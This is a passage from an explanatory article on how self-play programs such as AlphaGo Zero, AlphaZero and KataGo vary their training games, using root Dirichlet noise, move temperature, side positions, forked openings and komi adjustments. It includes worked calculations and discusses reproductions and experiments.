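# Exploration noise and varied training positions in self-play game programs

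## How a program learns from its own games

In self-play training, one neural network plays both sides of a game and learns from the resulting games. DeepMind made the method famous in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from random play without any human games. AlphaZero followed that year, learning chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go the same way. KataGo, an open-source Go program, later reached superhuman strength in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, a small fraction of what DeepMind had used.

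A self-play program learns only from positions in its own games. Without intervention, those games tend to repeat a few familiar lines of play. Developers therefore vary them by adding random noise to the search, selecting moves by chance, playing out side branches, and starting games from unusual positions.

### One turn of the loop

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy prior gives each move a probability before the program looks ahead. The value estimate predicts who will win, and in AlphaZero it ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

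Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many passes from the current position, called the root. Each pass follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once to estimate its value. It then goes back up the path, using the estimate to update each move's average value and adding one to each move's visit count. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes per move, and AlphaZero made 800.

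The program then plays a move based on the visit counts and searches again from the new position. When the game ends, there is a training record for each turn. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe each record as containing the position, the search's move probabilities, and the winner of the game.

The last two items are the targets. The policy target π is the distribution of visits over the moves at the root, and training pulls the policy prior P toward it. The value target z is the result of the game, and training pulls the value estimate v toward that. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use the same error measure for AlphaZero as for AlphaGo Zero:

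$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log P(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows with the error in the predicted result. The middle term, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the prior equals the visit distribution. The last term penalizes large network weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

This works because a network plays much better with search than without it. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own, while the full program was rated 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. The visit distribution is therefore usually a better guide to good moves than the prior that guided the search. Training moves the prior toward the visit distribution, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, in rounds of 25,000, and trained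 on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.

The program trains only on the positions that occur in its games. Before each move, the search examines hundreds of other positions, and the program uses the network's estimates for them to choose the move, but they are not added to the training data.

### How the search divides its visits

At every position in the tree the search picks the move with the highest score under a rule named PUCT. KataGo's version, which Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out, is in essence the same as DeepMind's:

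$$\text{PUCT}(a) = V(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here V(a) is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move a, from the point of view of the player to move. P(a) is the move's policy prior, and N(a) is its number of visits so far. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves b from the position. The constant c sets the weight of the second part, and KataGo uses 1.1.

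The second part is a bonus for moves that look plausible but have had few visits. It rises slowly as the search visits other moves and falls each time the search visits the move itself. Wu notes that if all moves had the same value, visits would end up roughly in proportion to the priors.

A move can therefore get too few visits for two reasons. If its prior is low, its bonus stays too small to rank it above other moves, and the search may never try it. If its first few visits return low value estimates, the search turns to other moves before looking deep enough to find out whether those estimates were right.

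In a search of 800 visits with c at 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.10 would get about 80 visits if all moves had equal values. If instead the leading move has a prior of 0.60 and ends with 700 visits, and the 0.10 move's average value is 0.5 lower, the 0.10 move gets about five. In the same search, a move with a prior of 0.0005 gets no visits, even if its initial value is set to the leader's, because its bonus reaches only about 0.016 by the end of the search, while the leader's is still about 0.027.

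An untried move has no average value, so each program needs a default. AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0. KataGo starts from the average value of the current position and normally subtracts a penalty, which makes it even harder for an unlikely move to get its first visit.

A Go board has up to 361 points to play on and most moves are bad, so spending little time on moves that look bad is usually what makes the search useful. But the search can also miss the rare good move that looks bad at first. In informal tests, Wu found that such a move could get no further search after a negative first evaluation.

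Training then makes the search even less likely to try the moves it has neglected. A move with no visits has a policy target of zero, so nothing in the error measure pushes its prior up. Because the probabilities must add up to one, any increase for the favoured moves lowers the total for the rest. The neglected move therefore starts the next search with a lower prior.

### Why the loop needs added randomness

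The loop described so far involves no chance. With the same network, the same number of visits and the rule "play the most visited move", the program would play much the same game every time, so the 25,000 games in one round of AlphaGo Zero would have been nearly identical. Small differences could still arise. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation, which shifts the estimates a little.

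In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used AlphaZero to compare variants of chess. They wanted 10,000 different games for each set of rules, but they describe the program as "approximately deterministic" for a given search depth and number of passes. They therefore drew the first 20 moves of every game (counting each player's moves separately) at random, with more visited moves more likely to be chosen.

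The problem is older than these programs. In the 1990s the backgammon program TD-Gammon learned through self-play to compete with the best human players, but similar attempts in chess and Go had disappointing results. One possible explanation is that backgammon's dice force at least some exploration, which *KnightCap*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, lists among several features that make the game suitable for self-play. They instead trained their chess program, KnightCap, against people and other programs on an internet server, to keep it from settling too early on one way of playing. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games. *TDLeaf(lambda)* reports that self-play by a deterministic program produced many "substantially similar games". A version trained on 600 games against itself, about twice as many as in the internet experiment, lost a 100-game match to the internet-trained version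 by 11 points to 89.

That result suggests that randomness helps, but it doesn't measure how much, because the internet opponents also brought different styles of play and knowledge that KnightCap lacked. Baxter and colleagues mention randomized move choice as another remedy, but they preferred internet play because an opponent's moves carry more information. AlphaZero later showed that self-play alone, with added randomness, was enough for chess. It won or drew all 100 games of its match against Stockfish, then a world-champion engine.

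AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add randomness that their games lack. They mix Dirichlet noise, a set of random weights, into the policy prior at the root of the search tree. They also use a move temperature, which sets how often the program plays a move other than the most visited one.

Repetition wastes computing time and, worse, can leave the network's errors uncorrected. If the network wrongly rates a move as losing, the program avoids it, so no game shows what happens after it. The error then disappears only if training on other positions happens to correct this estimate too. A move or kind of position that the network badly misjudges is called a blind spot.

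### Coverage, and whether the targets are right

Coverage means which positions appear in the training data, and how often. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, explain that the search improves on the prior only as long as the value estimates inside the tree are accurate enough, and that the accuracy of those estimates depends on which positions the program has visited and trained on. AlphaZero starts every game from the normal opening position and chooses moves at random only near the start, so many games end before it has explored much of what can happen late in a game.

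Stored positions are less varied than their number suggests, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a training run that took no more than about 30 positions from an average game, because using all of such similar positions might lead the network to fit those games too closely.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, illustrates poor coverage with an imagined chess program whose training got stuck on fights over the centre of the board. The program plays those fights well but has learned little about protecting its king, so it does badly against a differently trained opponent that attacks the king. Its games against itself would not reveal this weakness, because both sides share it.

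Claims that a program has "seen" a kind of position run together three things that can come apart.

With random noise on every move, nearly any legal position can occur in training, but this is a weak guarantee. If reaching a position takes five unusual moves, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, it occurs on average once in ten billion games, far more than the 21 million in AlphaZero's training run for Go.

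Training reduces the average error over all samples, so a rare kind of position has little effect on what the network learns. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training samples, so a kind of position that appears once in a million samples would have contributed about 240. Whether that is enough depends on how closely the position resembles common ones, because the network also applies what it has learned from similar positions, and can do so wrongly.

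The targets stored with a training position can be wrong. The value target records who won when the program played both sides, which can differ from who would have won with correct play. If neither side finds the refutation of a bad move, the game goes into the data as evidence that the move was good. A policy target has the same weakness, since it contains only what the search found. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that looked lost, including some it could have won, which gave those games the wrong value target. Its developers had it play out 10% of its games regardless, to measure how often this happened, and set the resignation threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%.

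Each game produces only one result, and the program assigns it to every position in the game, including those from long before the mistake that decided the outcome. Wu describes the value target as a single noisy binary result per game and considers the shortage of these results a main limit on learning.

A random move can improve coverage by taking the game somewhere new, but a bad one can also change the winner, in which case the positions before it are labelled with a misleading result. Trudeau and Bowling describe this trade-off: more randomness gives more varied positions to learn from, but the results come from weaker play. Playing more games does not resolve the problem, because if both sides misplay a position in the same way, further games repeat the same wrong answer.

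Self-play is bad at exposing such shared errors, and an outside opponent may do better. An adversary is a program that researchers train only to beat one opponent, the victim, which no longer learns. The adversary can therefore keep steering games into positions the victim misjudges, as adversaries have done to KataGo since 2022.

### The Go terms that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Black moves first, and either player may pass instead of placing a stone. Stones do not move once placed. In the scoring these programs use, each player's score is the number of intersections their stones occupy or surround at the end.

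Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. Players also use the word more loosely for stones that work together but do not yet touch. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent cannot capture a group with two separate eyes, because doing so would require filling both, and a stone placed in either eye would have no liberties while the other remains open. Go players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot avoid capture dead. A dead group may stay on the board for a long time before the opponent removes it, so judging its status often requires reading ahead.

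A ko is a situation in which a player captures one stone and the opponent can recapture immediately, restoring the earlier position. This could go on forever, so the ko rule forbids the immediate recapture. Superko is a broader rule that forbids any play that recreates an earlier position of the game.

Komi is the points, typically 7.5, that White receives to compensate for moving second. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board to offset the difference in strength.

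## 2017–2018: random noise and sampled moves in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero added randomness in two ways, applying Dirichlet noise before the search and a move temperature after it. AlphaZero adopted both later in 2017.

### The noise formula

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues define the prior that the search uses at the root as

$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(a) + \varepsilon\,\eta(a), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.25$$

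Here p(a) is the network's prior for move a, and η(a) is a random weight. The random weights of all legal moves add up to one, so three quarters of the total prior comes from the network and one quarter from the random weights.

If the network gives a move 0.05% and the move's random weight is close to zero, its prior at the root falls to 0.0375%. If the move receives a tenth of the random weight, its prior rises to about 2.5%, fifty times the network's figure. The extra weight is taken from the moves the network favours, so a move at 60% drops to 45% plus whatever the noise adds.

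### What a Dirichlet draw looks like

A Dirichlet distribution is a recipe for dividing a fixed total at random. AlphaGo Zero uses the same number α, the concentration, for every move, so no move has an advantage in advance. The concentration sets how lopsided a single draw is. At α = 100 the weights come out nearly equal every time. At α = 1 every possible division is equally likely. At α = 0.03, AlphaGo Zero's value, a small number of moves take most of the total and the rest get almost nothing. For K legal moves the probability density is

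$$f(\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K) = \frac{\Gamma(K\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha)^K}\prod_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i^{\,\alpha-1}$$

The factor in front, built from the gamma function Γ, only makes the probabilities add up to one. When α is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the density rises as weights approach zero, which is why most weights in such a draw are tiny.

An urn process gives the same result without the formula, and KataGo's method notes interpret the setting this way. The urn starts with one ball for each of the 361 points on an empty 19×19 board, each weighing 0.03, for a total of 10.83. Each ball's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight, and a drawn ball goes back with a new ball of weight 1 for the same point. The first draw is equally likely to pick any point. On the second, the new ball makes up 1 part in 11.83 of the total weight, so there is about an 8% chance of drawing it and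 repeating the point. As the draws continue, points picked early become more likely to be picked again, and each point's share of the total weight settles. Those settled shares are one Dirichlet draw.

KataGo's notes give the rule of thumb that the noise assigns a prior of about 2.5% to each of about ten random moves. Actual draws are more uneven. Calculated from the distribution for 361 moves, the average number of moves that gain more than 2.5 percentage points in a draw is only about two, and about seven gain more than one point.

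AlphaZero needed a different concentration, α, for each game because the number of legal moves differs. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues scale α in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves in a typical position, and they describe the noise as the only search setting they changed between games. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias in AlphaZero*, by Weiner, Montañez and colleagues, lists approximate move counts beside DeepMind's α values. The last two columns of the table below follow from the urn interpretation.

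| Game | Concentration α | Typical legal moves | Moves picked per search | Chance that a given move is picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.3 | 35 | 10.5 | 26% |
| Shogi | 0.15 | 80 | 12 | 14% |
| Go | 0.03 | 250 | 7.5 | 3% |

The noise therefore raises the priors of roughly ten moves per search in each game, which is a much larger share of the legal moves in chess than in Go. If the one good move in a position has a very low prior, the noise raises it in about one search in four in chess and one in 33 in Go. KataGo keeps the total concentration at 10.83 and divides it among the legal moves, so the concentration per move rises as the board fills up.

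### How many visits the noise buys

The PUCT rule shows how many visits a raised prior is worth. Late in a search, a move that still gets visits has about the same score as the leading move. If the move's average value is lower than the leader's by d, and the leader's own remaining bonus is B, setting the two scores equal gives

$$1 + N(a) \approx \frac{c\,P(a)\,\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{d + B}$$

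In a search of 800 visits with c at 1.1, a move whose prior the noise has raised to 2.5% has a numerator of 1.1 × 0.025 × 28.3, or about 0.78. If the leading move again has a prior of 0.60 and 700 visits, B is about 0.027.

If the lifted move's estimated value is 0.1 below the leader's, on the scale from −1 to +1, the fraction is about 6.1 and the move gets about five visits. If it is 0.5 below, the fraction is about 1.5 and the move gets at most one visit. If all moves had equal values, the lifted move would get its proportional share, 20 visits.

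If the position after the move has a higher value estimate than the leading move's average, the search keeps returning to the move until its average falls or it takes the lead. The noise therefore works well when the network gives a good move a low probability but gives the resulting position a high value. It works badly when the network also undervalues the position, because five visits add only five positions to the tree, and an advantage that appears ten moves later will usually lie beyond them.

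A move may not get even a first visit, because AlphaGo Zero gives untried moves a default value of 0. If the player's position is worth +0.3, every untried move starts 0.3 behind. With the same constants, a move with a prior of 2.5% then gets its first visit only after about 170 passes, and a move with a prior below about 1% gets no visits in 800 passes. If the position is worth −0.3, untried moves look better than the ones already tried, so the search samples them whatever their priors are.

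The noise makes the search try unusual moves but seldom changes which move the program plays. Silver and colleagues intended that any move might be tried, while the search could still reject the bad ones. Once the program always plays the most visited move, a move with five visits has no chance against one with 700. Earlier in the game, when the program samples moves in proportion to their visits, the noise has a small effect. If ten moves favored by the noise get one visit each out of 800, the program plays one of them on 1.25% of turns. Over 30 turns, that happens at least once in about three games out of ten.

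The extra visits also end up in the training data, because the visit distribution is the policy target. A move that gets five of 800 visits from the noise has a target of about 0.6% instead of zero. But the noise picks a given Go move in only about 3% of searches, so the average target is nearer 0.02%, which does very little to offset the decline of neglected moves. According to the notes for KataGo, if the search consistently undervalues some tactic, all the recent games repeat the mistake, and the prior for the move sinks to nearly zero. The notes describe Dirichlet noise as helpful against this but unable to prevent it alone.

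### Drawing the move by chance

Once the search is over, the visit counts become probabilities for the move to play:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The move temperature τ controls how strongly the program prefers the most visited move. Suppose three moves have 600, 150 and 50 visits.

| Temperature τ | 600 visits | 150 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
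| 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.6% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

AlphaGo Zero uses a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, 15 by each player, and a temperature close to 0 after that. In test matches, which measure strength, it plays the most visited move from the start.

The variety that sampling produces depends on how the visits are divided among the moves. With the split in the table at every turn, two games choose the same move about 60% of the time, and only about one pair of games in four million stays identical for 30 moves. Suppose that training makes the network more certain, and the visits split 95%, 4% and 1%. Two games then choose the same move about 90% of the time, and about one pair in 20 stays identical for 30 moves. The same temperature therefore yields less variety as visits concentrate on fewer moves, even if those moves are wrong.

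AlphaZero depends more on random noise and sampled moves than AlphaGo Zero did, because it does not randomly rotate and reflect the board. Chess and shogi lack the symmetry that these transformations require.

The AlphaZero papers are less clear about when sampling stops. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues write that the program selects moves in proportion to the root visit count, and they don't mention a 30-move limit. This would mean sampling for the whole game, except that they also state that all unlisted settings match AlphaGo Zero's, which would include the limit. In the December 2018 journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues write that the program chooses self-play moves either proportionally, for exploration, or greedily, for exploitation, but they give no move number in the main text. If the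 program sampled throughout, it would never choose greedily in self-play, so the limit probably stayed, which fits Trudeau and Bowling's description.

### Where each measure acts

The sampling covers only the opening. A game of Go typically runs to hundreds of moves, so most moves in an AlphaGo Zero game are not sampled. Later positions still vary because games that differ at move 30 continue to differ, but after that point the program always plays its preferred move.

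The program adds noise on every turn of the game, but only to the priors at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search uses the network's unaltered priors for both sides. For example, a plausible move by Black may lose to one surprising reply by White. While Black is choosing a move, the noise changes the priors for Black's moves but not for White's replies. If the network gives that reply a very low prior, Black's search will probably miss it and rate the move as good.

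The program can discover the refutation only if Black plays the move. White's search then starts from the resulting position, where the reply is a move at the root, and the noise may lead the search to try it. If White's search finds that the reply works, the reply's policy target in that position rises, training raises its prior, and Black's later searches start to find the refutation inside the tree. Root noise can therefore correct deeper parts of the search, but only through training and only for positions that come up in games.

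How much the noise helps therefore depends on how often a kind of position appears in the training data. A one-in-a-million position would have 240 samples in KataGo's main run, as calculated earlier. With that many samples in Go, the noise would fall on the right reply about seven times, and each time the reply would also have to look good within a few visits.

### What the randomness costs

A sampled blunder can give every position before it a misleading value target. Stopping the sampling after 30 moves limits this problem, because the program then plays its most visited move, and sampled blunders can no longer distort the labels of later positions. Sampling would do much more harm late in the game, where a position often has a single winning move. If a player must find the only winning move 20 times in a row, and the search gives that move 95% of the visits each time, a player sampling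 at a temperature of 1 finds all 20 only 36% of the time. Most of these won games would be recorded as losses, unless the opponent also blundered.

The noise does less harm than sampling moves, because the search can reject the moves it promotes. At worst it diverts a quarter of the visits, when the random moves look as good as the network's own choices. In the earlier example, ten promoted moves that each look 0.1 worse than the leading move use about 50 of the 800 visits. Those visits make the choice of move slightly less reliable and put some weight on bad moves in the policy target, which the network learns to reproduce. KataGo's notes mention small probabilities spread over all moves, which appear as the network is trained to predict the visits that noise causes.

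In one match, DeepMind's team had AlphaZero play a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book, a stored set of prepared moves. Because the book always gave the same replies, the team added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves. Silver and colleagues report that this avoided duplicate games but led to more losses, though AlphaZero still won the match by a large margin. They don't state how many losses the randomness caused.

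### Experiments on the concentration

The DeepMind papers give the noise settings but do not compare them with other values or with no noise. Weiner and colleagues tried to provide part of that missing comparison, first with a calculation and an artificial search problem, then with Connect Four, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four.

Their calculation measures how far a draw is from an even spread, using entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal. For K moves the average entropy of a draw is

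$$E[H] = \psi(K\alpha + 1) - \psi(\alpha + 1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of Γ. For an empty Go board and α = 0.03, this comes to the entropy of an even spread over about 19 moves. A lower concentration means a stronger bet on a few moves, which pays off only if that suits the game.

The artificial problem was a tree in which 5% of the end points at a fixed depth held a reward. A searcher could explore up to 200 nodes, following random weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at each node. When nodes had more branches, the best concentration was lower and the range of good values was narrower. Deeper rewards had a similar effect. This agrees with DeepMind's choice of a lower value for Go than for chess, but the test only loosely resembles AlphaZero. The searcher had no neural network, and it used random weights at every node, whereas AlphaZero uses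 them only at the root.

For Connect Four, the team trained ten networks at each of ten concentrations (α) between 0.01 and 100. Each network trained for 200 steps, with 50 self-play games per step and 40 states explored per search. The networks played a round-robin tournament with four games per pairing. Those trained at the best concentrations won about 45% of their games, against 32% at α = 100, where the noise is practically even. Many of the other games were draws. In a longer test with 800 training steps, five networks trained at α = 0.7 played five trained at α = 100, winning 45% of the games, losing 12% and drawing 43%.

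Weiner and colleagues write that statistical significance would take more tests. Their experiment compares uneven noise with even noise, since noise at α = 100 still adds 3.6 percentage points to the prior of each of the seven columns. It does not show how either would compare with no noise.

In a control test, the team had untrained networks play each other, and those with the lowest concentrations did best. Untrained networks have learned nothing from their noise settings, so this suggests that the noise was still on during the test games. If so, the 45% and 32% reflect both how well the programs play with noise and what they learned from it.

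The Connect Four results fit DeepMind's scaling rule reasonably well. Dividing a total of about ten by seven columns gives a concentration of about 1.4, close to the 1.0 that the team singles out as successful. But even a short search can try all seven moves, so these results are weak evidence about Go, where the difficulty is finding one unlikely move among hundreds.

### Noise and temperature in the early reproductions

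DeepMind didn't release its programs, so other groups had to rebuild them from the papers and settle the unclear points themselves. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a reproduction at Facebook AI Research that generated about 20 million self-play games on 2,000 graphics processors. An early version of the program won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

The AlphaGo Zero paper is unclear about whether the move temperature also applies to the policy target, because it uses the same symbol, π, for the probabilities that choose the move and for the target that the network learns from. If the paper is read literally, every target after move 30 would put its full weight on the most visited move, and the visits that other moves received because of the noise would disappear from the data. Tian and colleagues call this point ambiguous and used a temperature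 of 1 for the targets at every move, which keeps those visits in the data.

AlphaZero.jl, a reproduction of AlphaZero in the Julia programming language, uses a constant move temperature of 1 by default. According to its documentation page, *Training Parameters*, the typical schedule is a high temperature for the first moves and a low one afterwards. The page gives the exponent in the temperature formula as τ instead of 1/τ, which would reverse the effect the page describes.

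The developer changed the program's settings after studying Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modelled on AlphaZero. According to the forum thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, Leela Chess Zero uses one temperature, typically below 1, to choose a move after the search, and another, typically above 1, to flatten the network's priors before the search. This combination makes the search broader and the play more careful, whereas a high move temperature adds variety by playing weaker moves. The developer expected the change to bring a significant improvement in Connect Four, but the post gives no measurement.

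Tian and colleagues varied the search rule's constant c, which scales the bonus at every level of the tree, but didn't test different noise settings. In shortened training runs with c at 0.5, 1.5 and 5, 1.5 gave the strongest program. They explain that the search explores too little when c is too low, and spreads its visits too widely to look far ahead when c is too high.

Even after 20 million games, ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, a common tactic in Go. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, often right across the board. Whether the capture succeeds can depend on a single distant stone. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them late. On 100 test positions taken from games on a server for Go programs, ELF OpenGo still made mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally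 helped but did not eliminate the mistakes. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's design leads it to memorize particular cases, so the ladder results don't isolate the effect of the noise.

The group also ran into a loss of variety twice. Early in training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less diverse. To correct this, the program trained on equal numbers of Black and White wins. Much later, the group continued training at a very low learning rate, so each step changed the network only slightly. The program barely improved and its strength became unstable. Tian and colleagues suggest that the self-play games may have become too similar, either because the network had reached its limit or because successive networks were nearly identical. They proposed keeping more of the older games in the training data.

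## 2019: forked games and randomized openings in KataGo

AlphaZero gets its variety from noise at the root and from sampled moves near the start of each game. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, uses both. It also opens its games with random moves played without search, examines some moves that it didn't choose, forks some games early, and varies the komi, the rules and the board size.

People use Go programs to review their own games, which contain handicap stones, mistakes and odd openings that two strong programs would never produce. Training only on expert self-play would leave such positions out, so Wu added some to the training data.

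### Openings without a search

KataGo begins each self-play game by sampling r moves from the policy prior, without search. It draws r from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04 × b², where b is the width of the board. The mean is about 14 moves on a 19×19 board and about three on a 9×9 board. About half of the 19×19 openings last ten moves or fewer, and one in eight lasts more than 30.

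AlphaGo Zero also randomizes its openings, but it searches first and samples moves in proportion to their visit counts, so it rarely plays a move that the search rejects. KataGo samples opening moves from the network's prior without searching, so it plays a move with a 1% prior one time in a hundred, even if a search would reject it. If the network gives 5% of its probability in each position to moves that a search would reject, a 14-move opening includes at least one of them about half the time.

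These opening moves do little harm to the training targets. They are played without a search, so they have no visit distribution to use as a policy target, and any blunder comes before the searched part of the game begins. A blunder can still leave one player far behind, and the network learns less from a game whose result is hardly in doubt. The openings also reflect the network's own move probabilities, so a move with a prior of one in 100,000 almost never appears in them.

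A later version of KataGo changed this step by drawing one komi for setting up the board and another for playing the game, according to the release note, KataGo's *Distributed Training*. Komi is one of the network's inputs and affects which opening moves it prefers, so the old method had presumably tied each komi to the openings that suit it. The developers believed that this had limited the variety of the games. They expected the change to improve learning in the long run, particularly on small boards, but the note gives no measurement.

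### A move temperature that falls during the game

After the opening, KataGo searches before every move and samples from the visits, as AlphaGo Zero does in its first 30 moves. The move temperature T starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.2, with a half-life in turns equal to the width of the board. On a 19×19 board, if the half-life applies to the gap above 0.2, the temperature at turn t is

$$T(t) = 0.2 + 0.6 \times 2^{-t/19}$$

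The table shows how this affects two moves, one with 1% of the visits when the leading move has 90%, and one with half as many visits as the leading move. Each figure is the move's chance of selection as a share of the leading move's chance.

| Turn | Temperature | Move with 1% against 90% | Move with half the leader's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 42% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 25% |
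| 38 | 0.35 | 3 in a million | 14% |
| Late in the game | 0.2 | 2 in 10 billion | 3% |

By turn 100 the temperature is within 0.02 of its floor, so for most of a long game it stays close to the value in the bottom row. KataGo still varies its choice at that temperature when two moves have similar numbers of visits, but it almost never plays a move with far fewer visits than the top one.

Lowering the temperature after the opening avoids most of the damage that late sampling would do. In the earlier example, where a player must find the only winning move 20 times in a row, the chance of success rises from 36% at a temperature of 1 to nearly 100% at 0.2. But sampling then adds almost no unusual moves after the opening, so KataGo needs another way to learn about them.

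### Side positions

In 2.5% of positions, KataGo also tries a move other than the one it plays in the game. It runs a full search on the position after that move and stores the result as a training record, without affecting the main game.

KataGo draws the alternative move from the policy prior at one of three temperatures. In 70% of cases the temperature is 1, which leaves the prior unchanged. In 25% it is 2, which makes each move's probability proportional to the square root of its prior, so a move with a hundredth of the favourite's prior is a tenth as likely to be chosen. In the remaining 5% the temperature is infinite, which makes all legal moves equally likely.

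Root noise isn't applied to the opponent's replies inside the search tree, and side positions help with this weakness. KataGo creates a side position by playing a doubtful move outside the main game. Any surprising reply is then a move at the root, where noise can raise its prior. Wu says the aim is to have some data on how to refute moves that a full search might not play.

Side positions also avoid part of the trade-off between coverage and reliable results that Trudeau and Bowling describe. A bad move in a side position can't change the winner of the main game, so it can't cause earlier positions to be labeled with the wrong result.

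Most branches are very short. KataGo continues a random quarter of them for one more move, then a quarter of those for another, and so on. The chance that a branch reaches at least k moves is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{length} \ge k) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{k-1}$$

Of these side branches, 25% reach two moves, 6% reach three, 1.6% reach four and 0.4% reach five. The average branch has 1.33 moves. Side positions therefore train the network on single mistakes, but rarely on unusual plans that take many moves. An opponent that follows such a plan soon reaches positions that the side branches don't cover.

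Moves that the network rates at practically zero are also rare in side positions, because only the uniform draws are likely to select them. KataGo branches in 2.5% of positions and draws uniformly in 5% of those branches, so if there are 250 legal moves, it tries a particular one of these low-rated moves this way about once in 200,000 turns on which it is available. If a kind of position occurs a thousand times in a training run, KataGo will almost certainly never try that move there.

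Wu describes the side positions as a small percentage of the training data. Their share may be larger than 2.5%, because KataGo records only a quarter of ordinary turns but every side position. If the program branches on 2.5% of all turns, side positions make up about 12% of the records.

### Where the side positions get their values

KataGo uses the search's estimate of the chance of winning as the value target for a side position, rather than playing the position out to see who wins. This takes less computation than playing a whole game and gives a smoother target than a single win or loss.

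The estimate averages hundreds of network evaluations from positions further down the tree, so it corrects the network's misjudgment of a position if the network judges the continuations correctly. If the network misjudges the continuations too, the average would repeat the mistake, and training would reinforce it. This is an inference from the method, and Wu does not report how often it happens.

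Suppose the network evaluates a doomed group of stones as safe, and the search is too shallow to find the capture. The side position then enters the training data with a high value for the player whose group is doomed. In a full game, the opponent might eventually capture the stones, perhaps by accident, and the result would contradict the network's evaluation. Both sides might also overlook the capture until the end, so a full game doesn't always expose the error.

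Besides the winner, KataGo's network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. Wu suggests that the ownership target is especially useful when a supposedly safe group dies. It marks the stones that the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not identify. Side positions also lack these score and ownership targets because they have no final board, so a side position that could teach the network that a group can die is missing the most direct evidence.

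### Early forks

KataGo also forks 5% of its games near the start. It draws the turn for the fork from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.025 × b², where b is the board width, which is about nine moves on a 19×19 board. At that turn it chooses three to ten moves uniformly at random, evaluates each with a single run of the network, and plays the best one. It then adjusts the komi to make the game even and plays the new game to the end as normal.

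The komi adjustment keeps the result informative. If Black loses 12 points through the forced choice, a komi of 7 would leave White a clear favourite, and White's win would provide little information. Lowering the komi to −5, which gives the compensation to Black, makes the game close again.

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier program whose self-play games on a 7×7 board occasionally branch with a new komi when the position is uneven. Its network learns how the chance of winning depends on the komi, so it needs examples with different values. KataGo's forks also change a move, and Wu uses them mainly to produce unusual openings, such as ones that start in the centre of the board. They also cover unusual joseki, the standard corner sequences.

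Because the program picks the candidates uniformly, the policy prior does not affect which moves it considers. With an average of 6.5 candidates and about 350 empty points, a given point is a candidate in roughly one fork out of 54. KataGo's main run had 4.2 million games, so it made about 210,000 forks. If half of those were on the 19×19 board, each point would have been a candidate in nearly 2,000 of them.

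The move must then get a higher value estimate from the network than the other candidates. Those are also random moves and usually weak, so a decent move can still be chosen if the network slightly undervalues it. A good move with a very low value estimate will almost never be chosen. The forks can therefore correct a prior that is too low more easily than a wrong value estimate.

Unlike side positions, forked games end with a real winner and a final board. But they fork early, and both sides play normally again after the first odd move, so strange mid-game positions still have to arise some other way.

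KataGo's randomized openings and forked games are both ways of choosing where self-play games begin. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) treats them as early examples of such methods, describing them as random policy moves and slightly modified positions from past games.

### Handicaps, komi, rules and board sizes

In 5% of games, KataGo gives Black a random number of extra moves at the start, drawn from the policy prior, with a maximum of three on a 19×19 board. In 90% of these games, it compensates White by adding the network's expected score difference to the komi, repeating the step several times. The other 10%, or 0.5% of all games, stay unbalanced.

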